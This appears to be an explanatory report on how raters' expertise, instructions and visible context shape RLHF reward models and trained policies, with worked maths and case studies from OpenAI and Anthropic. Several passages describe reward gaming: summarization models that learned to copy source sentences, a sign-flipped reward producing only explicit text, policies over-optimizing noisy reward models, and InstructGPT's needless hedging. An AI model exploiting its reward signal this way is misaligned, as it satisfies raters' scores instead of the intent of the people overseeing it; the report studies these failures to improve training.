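# How Raters' Expertise, Instructions and Visible Information Shape What Reward Models Learn

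## How raters' choices become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. After its first and largest round of training, a language model continues text, so given a question, it may add more questions. Developers want it to answer well, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. In RLHF, developers collect many such comparisons, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

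Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a broad range of written requests to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT. ChatGPT then made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI models now make some of the comparisons too, though developers mostly don't disclose the proportions.

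The human comparisons used to train a reward model come from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a set of paid workers, and that those preferences depended partly on the workers' instructions and the setting in which they received them.

### From a choice to a score

A language model writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. A rater, a person who judges AI responses for training or evaluation, reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the pick make up a preference pair.

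A preference label leaves out some of what the rater knew. Many interfaces ask how much better the preferred response is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training. The label also records only that the rater judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model with a new last layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

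P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85.

An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.20.

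Training finds the scores by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the reward model predicts the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the preference pairs

The loss is small when the response the rater chose scores well above the other one, and it grows as the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. With a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, a label for A adds 0.36 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.20. If a hundred raters judged this pair and seventy chose A, the average loss would be lowest at that gap. A wider gap would reduce the loss a little on the seventy labels for A but increase it by more on the thirty for B.

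The gap between two scores, or "rewards", is an estimate of how a vote among raters would split. In practice, more than one rater rarely judges the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a single worker label most comparisons to save money, so the reward model had to infer the split from similar pairs.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

The language model now in training goes by the name of policy. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No rater takes part at this stage. The policy objective is

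maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward.

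The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates raters' preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it stops the policy from drifting to kinds of response on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and that it preserves some variety in the policy's responses. They also give the known exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

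If A and B in the example pair start out equally likely, that solution with β = 1 turns their score gap of 0.85 into A being about 2.3 times as likely as B, which matches the raters' 70–30 split. With β = 0.1, A becomes roughly 4,800 times as likely. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they can still turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the policy, so whatever tipped that majority matters a good deal.

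Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the solution in reverse. Given a policy and its starting model, one can calculate the score gaps for which that policy would be the best. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, applying the Bradley–Terry loss to score gaps calculated from the two models' probabilities, and needs no separate reward model.

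### Who judges, what they are told, what they can see

Much of a label can depend on information outside the two responses being compared. In an invented example, a user mentions early in a conversation that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and several messages later asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?"

Response A is a friendly yes, with a standard dose of ibuprofen and a reminder to take it with food. Response B is shorter and less welcome: ibuprofen raises this user's risk of bleeding, paracetamol is the usual first choice, and a pharmacist can confirm.

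In the starting case, a pharmacist reads the whole conversation, follows instructions that put accuracy first, and chooses response B. We can then change one of these conditions at a time while keeping both responses the same.

- Replace the pharmacist with someone who has no medical training and has never heard of warfarin. Response B may look alarmist, and A answers the question. The label can become A.
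- Keep the pharmacist, but change the instructions to "judge only tone and clarity; other staff check the facts". A pharmacist who follows them may well choose A.
- Keep the pharmacist and the original instructions, but show only the last message. Ibuprofen is an ordinary remedy for a headache, and B's warning now has no visible basis. The label can become A again.

This report examines the effects of three conditions: who judges, what raters are told and what they can see. The rater pool is the set of people whose judgments make up one dataset. It may consist of domain experts, who have training or professional experience in the subject of the response, or of crowdworkers, whom a developer recruits through a general online platform without screening them for knowledge of the subject. Time limits and pay also matter here, because a pharmacist with only twenty seconds may not have time to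 apply their expertise. The guidelines are the written instructions, definitions and examples that tell raters what to reward. The visible context is the information raters can see, including earlier messages, sources, the user's situation, the output of any tools and what happened afterwards.

The InstructGPT researchers wrote the guidelines themselves and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The raters could not see where a response would be used. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect the labels and, through them, the model.

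### Slips, shared mistakes and real disagreement

When two raters choose differently, at least three things could be going on, and they call for different remedies.

Random errors, such as those caused by misreading, misclicking or fatigue, don't consistently favor one kind of response. Their effect on the combined label shrinks as more raters judge the same pair. If each rater independently gets a pair wrong 30% of the time, a majority of nine gets it wrong about 10% of the time. In a reward model, random error narrows the gap between two responses' scores but leaves them in the right order, as long as raters are right more often than wrong.

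Systematic error leans one way. Raters who have never heard of warfarin will tend to miss the same danger, and a thousand more of them will miss it too. Extra labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong order. The cure has to be a change in the conditions: different raters, better guidelines, or more context. (Mixing careful and careless raters in one pool raises difficulties of its own, as does information that no rater can see.)

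Two people can know the same facts and still want different things from an answer, and this difference of values is not an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates noise in the labels from ambiguity in the preference itself. Its examples of ambiguity are a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long, and caution that suits a dangerous subject but can annoy in casual conversation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that the diversity gained by recruiting a more varied pool of raters is lost if training collapses several acceptable answers into one target.

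The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the split between labels, not the reasons for it. Seventy labels for A and thirty for B could mean that everyone would prefer A on reflection but three in ten raters slipped, that three in ten have different priorities, or that everyone would choose B if they knew about the bleeding risk but only three in ten did. The score gap is 0.85 in every case.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a label records a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no stable opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In their view, disagreement is mostly random error only when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold settled views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a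 clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but contested comparisons often do not. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, so an apparent clash of values may be a fault in the guidelines. Asking the same question twice will not expose the mismatch, because each rater may answer with perfect consistency.

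They also tested for inconsistency in two existing datasets of human feedback. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors that cancel out are unlikely to explain changes this large. Some of the shift in averages could still come from people answering at random, which pulls averages on a bounded scale towards the middle, but a model trained on those averages would be affected either way.

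### The links between a rater and a model

To show that a condition of rating changes how a model behaves, evidence has to cover three links:

1. from condition to label: the raters choose differently;
2. from label to reward model: the different choices produce different scores;
3. from reward model to behaviour: the different scores produce a policy that acts differently.

A result about one link does not establish the next.

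A reward model fits one set of scores to thousands of pairs, so scattered changes in the labels may average out. Ouyang and colleagues divided their workers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Swapping individuals therefore made little difference, but all the workers had gone through the same recruitment and followed the same guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if crowdworkers were replaced with experts such as pharmacists.

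Bad labels may also fail to average out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models tend to memorise the errors in their data, and that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human comparisons, are noise. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because any such estimate depends on deciding which labels are wrong, and that is disputed on contested prompts. The clustering matters more than the exact figure, because if errors are concentrated on hard medical questions, thousands of easy comparisons about holiday plans will not correct them.

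Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of pairs that they put in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that accuracy is not enough, because training also needs the scores to be spread out across the responses that the policy is likely to write. When the scores are close together, the gradient is very small, and the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the scores' variance. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The proof of this comparison covers a simplified kind of policy, but experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

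In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of reward models and checked how well its results predicted the quality of policies trained against them. The test was a useful guide, but choosing the top-scoring reward model did not guarantee a good policy. Policy performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models. Better labels could therefore make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy.

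InstructGPT often hedged, even on simple questions such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own guidelines, which told workers to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, the instruction affected all three links, because workers favoured hedged answers, the reward model learned to score them higher, and the policy learned to produce them. Confirming this would require labelling the same responses without that instruction, then using the new labels to train a second reward model and a second policy.

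## What developers have reported about their raters and instructions

Developers typically learn about their raters the way OpenAI did with the cannonball answer. They train a model, notice an odd habit, review how they collected the labels, and offer an explanation. These accounts are useful because they describe real workforces labelling at full scale, but they have no control group, so an explanation like OpenAI's remains a well-informed suspicion.

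### The summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early example, also from OpenAI. The researchers used human choices to train a version of GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw a text with four summaries and picked the best. Their few lines of written instructions described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as containing information that was not in the text. The researchers also supplied about a hundred comparisons they had judged themselves.

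After training on 60,000 labels, the model had largely stopped writing its own summaries. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It chose sentences with some skill, skipping greetings and other preamble, and the researchers called their models "smart copiers".

The raters preferred the copied summaries to ones that people had written for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text, which took no training to produce, to the trained model's summaries by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

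The raters may have chosen copied summaries because they took the guidelines literally. The guidelines penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or running separate sentences together.

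That explains why raters preferred copying to bad paraphrase, but not why they preferred it to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were mainly looking for copying because they could work quickly that way, since it is easy to check whether a sentence appears in the source. The researchers were collecting labels continuously while the model trained, with a fast turnaround, which made quality control so hard that they failed to catch the habit.

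The agreement figures loosely fit the idea that raters shared a shortcut the researchers did not use. Such raters should agree more with each other than with the researchers. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. Guessing would give 25%. But the samples were small, and the paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and raters, so the gap between 46% and 38% is weak evidence of a shared shortcut.

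An accident in the same project gives more direct evidence that a written rule can affect what a reward model learns. In another task, raters chose the happiest continuation of a story, with instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and later found that the model had learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The reward model had evidently learned the rule from the raters' labels, and it scored such text so low that the reversed reward favored it over everything else. Some raters might have marked explicit text down without the rule, but nobody tested this.

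### Closer supervision, and everything else that changed

A year later, many of the same researchers tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They concluded from the copying models that raters and researchers had different ideas of quality, and they rebuilt the rating process to bring those ideas into agreement.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who stayed on could reach the researchers through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. The researchers switched from collecting labels continuously to sending out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check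 the labels. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so raters gained nothing directly by rushing. Speed still mattered a little, because new raters had to meet minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

One change was to have raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. Someone who has already read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them, and the researchers found that this step exposed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed.

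On one set of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After an adjustment for length, raters preferred the larger trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

These results don't show that better-supervised raters reduced the copying, because the researchers also changed the models and the training. The new models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million. The researchers also revised the training algorithm and, most importantly, began reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried that starting point in 2019, with the old raters and instructions, and whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news. The starting point alone could therefore account for most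 of the drop in copying. Even with that starting point, however, only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries in 2019 passed the researchers' accuracy check.

It is better to compare how the two groups of raters judged copied text, because taking a post's first three sentences is a fixed rule that doesn't improve when the models do. The 2019 raters preferred those sentences to human-written summaries for 97% of Reddit posts, while Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts with their raters. This is the best evidence in either paper that the new labeling procedure changed the labels. However, the later project filtered its Reddit posts for quality and kept only those with human summaries of a certain length, so the human summaries may have improved too.

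The closely supervised raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them when they checked. So some of the rater behavior that had looked like a lazy shortcut in 2019 was probably a fair judgment that the reference summaries were poor.

The project had recruited and trained its raters carefully, and the reward model did not improve when it excluded the raters who agreed least with the researchers or the labels given with low confidence. Using the majority label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. That choice makes sense if most of the remaining errors were random rather than shared among raters.

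### Screened contractors and trusted crowdworkers

Summarization is a narrow task, and researchers can decide for themselves what makes a good summary by reading a Reddit post, but general assistants receive questions on all kinds of subjects, some of them sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this wider range of questions around the start of 2022, and they managed their raters very differently.

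For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors through a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize offensive speech. The test therefore selected for sensitivity and agreement with OpenAI's staff, not for knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. Raters were generally told to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, which avoids some bad labels but leaves the reward model with fewer examples on those questions.

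A second group of raters from the same suppliers took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly. A benefit from screening could easily disappear in these overall averages, because the screening was aimed mainly at sensitive material, which made up about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

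The guidelines have a clearer link to the model's behaviour. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation. Under the evaluation guidelines, a more helpful response could win only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. A casual yes to the warfarin patient would fail that test. But the reward model had learned from labels collected under the earlier priority.

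Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that in most cases it did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The priority given to raters would tend to encourage this behavior. The researchers chose that priority knowingly, because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions that they wanted to leave for later. But a model that follows instructions better will also follow bad ones better, whatever its raters thought about harm. The researchers did not train a version under the other priority, so the size of the priority's effect is unknown.

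In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked ones. Workers held conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers decided which workers to keep by reading what they had written in these conversations, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions will also judge well. They did not select workers by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

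At the selection stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Most of the final dataset came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where work went much faster than on Upwork. On Upwork, the researchers could easily pay by the hour and found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations. Workers complained when a slower version of the model held them up, and Anthropic raised their pay.

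When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Testing a link takes one click, so few raters who skip it are likely to do slower checks, such as looking up a drug interaction.

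Yet the reward models trained on these labels did well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues had built. The researchers took this as confirmation that the models had learned what was intended from the workers' data. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been random. The preference for responses with dead links looks systematic, though, because those responses appear well sourced.

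The two companies' raters also differed in how much they knew about what the user wanted. Anthropic's workers judged replies to messages they had written themselves, so they knew what they had meant. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts and had to guess what the customer had meant. At one point OpenAI asked them to mark responses as potentially harmful, but it stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

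### How much to write down

The one firm distinction in Anthropic's instructions was between helpfulness and harm. In ordinary conversations, workers picked the more helpful reply. In others, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers could use as the rejected response in training. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so the instructions also affected which conversations were available to judge. Helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming ones tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believed that this difference had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

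Keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate also let Anthropic make a rare comparison. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the company trained some models on the helpfulness labels alone and others on both sets, and that the models trained on both were significantly more harmless. The question put to raters visibly affected the final model, but it was not the only difference. The harmlessness labels came with their own provocative prompts, so models trained on both sets had also seen more of that material.

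The summarization team ranked its criteria, from faithfulness to the essence of the post at the top to style at the bottom. But it told raters that there were no hard rules for weighing one against another, and that they would learn this through practice and feedback. This approach depends on the feedback, because a rater choosing between a clear but slightly inaccurate summary and an accurate but muddled one has to know how much weight to give each fault. Ziegler and colleagues had found that even the researchers struggled to do this consistently. They suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, since two people can agree that a fault exists without agreeing that it is the worst one.

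By 2024 OpenAI was writing out the trade-offs for some safety questions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) write that researchers preparing instructions for safety raters must list rules specific enough that different raters will reach the same judgment. One simplified rule uses a seven-point scale to score responses to a request that the model should firmly refuse. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7, each undesirable quality, such as a judgmental tone, takes off a point, and any refusal that contains the forbidden content anyway gets 1. A polite refusal with one sentence of moralizing therefore gets 6, whatever the rater personally thinks of moralizing.

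When the rules are that detailed, human raters may add little. Mu and colleagues used such rules to build a safety reward directly from a set of simple statements about each response, and combined it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. This removes the variation between raters, but it also means that no rater can disagree if a rule is wrong.

### Three jobs for a rater

OpenAI treated disagreement with its researchers as a reason not to hire someone, while Anthropic did not measure it until afterwards. Both policies can be sensible because the companies wanted different things from their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might be doing.

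Under what he calls extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They are supposed to choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under evidence, raters know something the designers don't, which may be a fact about the world or about what some community thinks. Under authority, a representative group of people, much like a legislature, gets a say in how a system behaves because of who they are. The designers have a reason to follow the group's decisions even when they disagree.

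| The rater's job | Whom to recruit | A question that suits it | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between raters |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between raters |
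| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is a poor test, because real views differ |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to say this? | Agreement is again a poor test |

Coyne classes both summarization projects and InstructGPT as extension. On this view, the 2019 raters failed at their job even if every copied summary was accurate, because the researchers had wanted something else. He classes Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence. Its 63% agreement rate would be a failure if the company wanted copies of its own judgment, but a company seeking independent opinions about helpfulness wants some disagreement with its staff. The dead links are a failure under either reading, because whether a link works is a matter of fact and the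 raters did not supply that information.

The same distinction determines who should judge the question about ibuprofen and warfarin. A developer's staff have no special knowledge of drug interactions, so testing a pharmacist's labels against theirs would reject good labels. Coyne recommends the factual kind of evidence for questions such as medication doses. He thinks the designers may decide whether an assistant should sound cheerful or neutral, since it is their product. He would consult the community on whether a word in a song lyric is offensive, and would give a representative group real authority over how an assistant should handle political controversy. Accountability is a reason to leave more decisions to the designers, because a company that defers to its raters can also blame them.

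He advises splitting rating into separate tasks, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. This costs more, and as he admits, it doesn't settle how much each task should count when the results conflict. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a warmer answer is worth a small loss of accuracy.

The classification is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Coyne bases his reading of InstructGPT partly on a statement by Ouyang and colleagues that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, but the same passage also lists the preferences of the raters and of OpenAI's customers. The screening test is better evidence for his reading than this statement. Coyne also suggests that Anthropic weakened its raters' independence by discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was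 fair and to hear about problems.

Coyne is more convincing on unclear instructions. A rater told to make sure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. The InstructGPT evaluation guidelines define all three words at some length, but raters decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The answer depends on the rater's own taste, and OpenAI had selected these raters for agreeing with its researchers. Coyne conjectures that mixing standards in this way may help explain why raters so often disagree, and he calls for experiments to test this.

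### Why the cases do not settle cause

The 77% agreement reported for Stiennon's trained raters and the 63% for Anthropic's less closely supervised crowdworkers measure different things, so the gap is not good evidence that closer supervision raises agreement. Within Stiennon and colleagues' own project, raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the rater and on how similar the two summaries were. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% once they had talked a case over. A developer with equally good raters can therefore get a lower figure just by asking about closer pairs, which tends to happen as a model improves and both of its responses become decent.

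Raters also change during a project. Bai and colleagues retrained their model about once a week on fresh labels and saw it improve, but warned that the quality of their workers had probably risen over the same period. The summarization team checked for a related problem by including the same kind of comparison, between an early model's summaries and the human-written ones, in most batches. The raters' preference stayed roughly constant, so their standards had probably not drifted much. This check takes little effort and is about as close to a control as these projects come.

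Developers often ask the same sort of people to supply the labels and to judge the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues called this dangerous, since success may show only that the model has learned what those raters reward. Their copying model scored very well with raters, and the researchers found the problem because they could compare the summaries with the articles. If a model makes a mistake about a drug interaction, neither the raters nor the researchers may know enough to notice, and the developer's report will then omit it.

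## What theory predicts when raters of unequal skill are pooled

In a developer's project, the raters, instructions and model tend to change together. A theoretical analysis can change only the raters and work out what a reward model would learn from them, but it requires assumptions about how each kind of rater behaves.

### Two experts and eight hurried raters

In a hypothetical example with invented percentages, a prompt has two responses. Response A is correct and plainly written, and Response B is wrong but sounds very confident. Domain experts choose A 90% of the time. Hurried raters, who notice the tone but don't have time to check the facts, choose A 30% of the time. The developer pools the labels and trains one reward model on them, without data on who gave each label.

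If experts supply 20% of the labels, the share for A is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that share into a score gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.42 / 0.58) ≈ −0.32

The wrong answer gets the higher score. Experts on their own would have produced a gap of +2.20 in favour of the right one.

This error is systematic, so more labels from the same pool won't correct it. Collecting nine labels for each pair and keeping the majority verdict makes it worse, because the majority of nine random members of this pool would side with A only about 31% of the time. A larger share of experts does help. With a fraction f of experts, the share for A is 0.30 + 0.60f, which exceeds one half when f exceeds one third.

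If people who flip a coin replace the hurried raters, the share for A becomes 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.58, and the gap is +0.32. The right answer still comes out ahead, even though four labels in five are pure noise. Unlike systematic error, which can reverse the gap, random error shrinks it.

Optimization can turn a gap as small as 0.32 into a strong preference for one response. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and A and B are equally likely at the start, the exact solution to the policy objective gives odds of A against B of e^(−0.32/0.1), or about 0.04 to 1. Counting only these two responses, the policy gives the correct answer about 4% of the time. With the coin-flippers in the pool, it would do so about 96% of the time. The turning point is sharp, as the same calculation shows for other mixes of experts and hurried raters.

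| Experts in the pool | Labels for A | Score gap | A's share after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 30% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 54% | +0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

In a real training run the change would be less abrupt.

The hurried raters do so much damage because they err in the same direction on the same kind of prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about errors caused by the raters' state when they judge. These errors push choices one way, concentrate on the prompts where that state affects judgment, and can be shared by everyone working under the same conditions. A reward model is therefore likely to learn them, for instance by giving more reward to wording the affected raters favoured. The paper predicts this from earlier results about noisy labels in other kinds of machine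 learning and does not measure it in a reward model.

### How much random error a reward model can take

The prediction about coin-flippers is easier to test, because anyone can add random errors to a dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a set proportion of pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They describe accuracy as largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, though at 30% the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

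As labelling errors increased, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, which is what the arithmetic suggests. The predictions became less certain but still favoured the same responses. If 90% of raters prefer a response and a random 30% of labels are swapped, 66% of the labels still favour it, and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for graded labels, which record how strongly a rater prefers a response. With a quarter of the labels random, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. The paper also reports almost no loss from "systematic shift noise". This is consistent with the worked example, because a shift can change how strongly a graded label favours a response without changing which response it favours.

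Label noise harms policies more than it harms reward models' accuracy. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses AI models as simulated raters, tested reward models trained with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of labels flipped. At 25% and above, selecting harder for a high reward score eventually made responses worse in the simulated raters' judgment, an effect called over-optimization. With no labels flipped, responses kept improving. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained against a reward model with clean labels had a 74.3% win rate, compared with 48.7% for one trained against a noisy reward model. The second policy also drifted further from its starting point, and its quality fell late in training, as scored by a separate reward model standing in for a human expert.

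Real raters don't make mistakes uniformly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) more realistically simulated raters who erred more often when two responses were close in quality, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. The paper compared the Bradley–Terry method with a simpler classifier that learns, for each response separately, whether it tends to win, and judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier held up better as errors increased.

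The error rate in this setup depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on the raters' acuity. Sun and colleagues worked out a case in which raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the raters' acuity or the spread in quality among the responses raises that to 77.8%.

None of these error-rate simulations reproduces the hurried raters. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is right at least half the time on every pair, and randomly swapping fewer than half the labels still leaves most of them right wherever they were mostly right to begin with. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* similarly criticizes methods for handling noisy labels because most assume that errors do not depend on the prompt. Suppose that 5% of a dataset consists of questions like the one above, on which 58% of labels are wrong, and that raters get only 5% wrong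 elsewhere. About 8% of all labels are then wrong, which is well within the range that reward models tolerate, but the labels still favor the wrong answer on every one of those questions.

### Pooling works like an election

With only two responses to score, a reward model gives the higher score to the one most labels favor. But when it scores many responses on one scale, the response that most labels favor in a given pair can get the lower score.

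Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's skill, the rater's income and the instructions in force that day. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to labels influenced by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

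Suppose there is also a third response, C, which is wrong and rambling. Experts now make up 60% of the pool and always rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% are hurried raters who always rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, plain) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (wrong, confident) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (wrong, rambling) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

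Most raters prefer response A to B and to C, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, which implies that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% do. B scores higher because every rater prefers it to C. Without C, A would have come first. A response's reward therefore depends on which other responses the developer compared it with, as well as on who the raters were.

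The example also shows how raters could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the hurried raters had ranked the responses B, A, C, then A would have won by 80% to 70%. By ranking A last, whether sincerely or not, they get B rewarded. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under a Borda count can have this incentive to misreport, and that raters can have it too.

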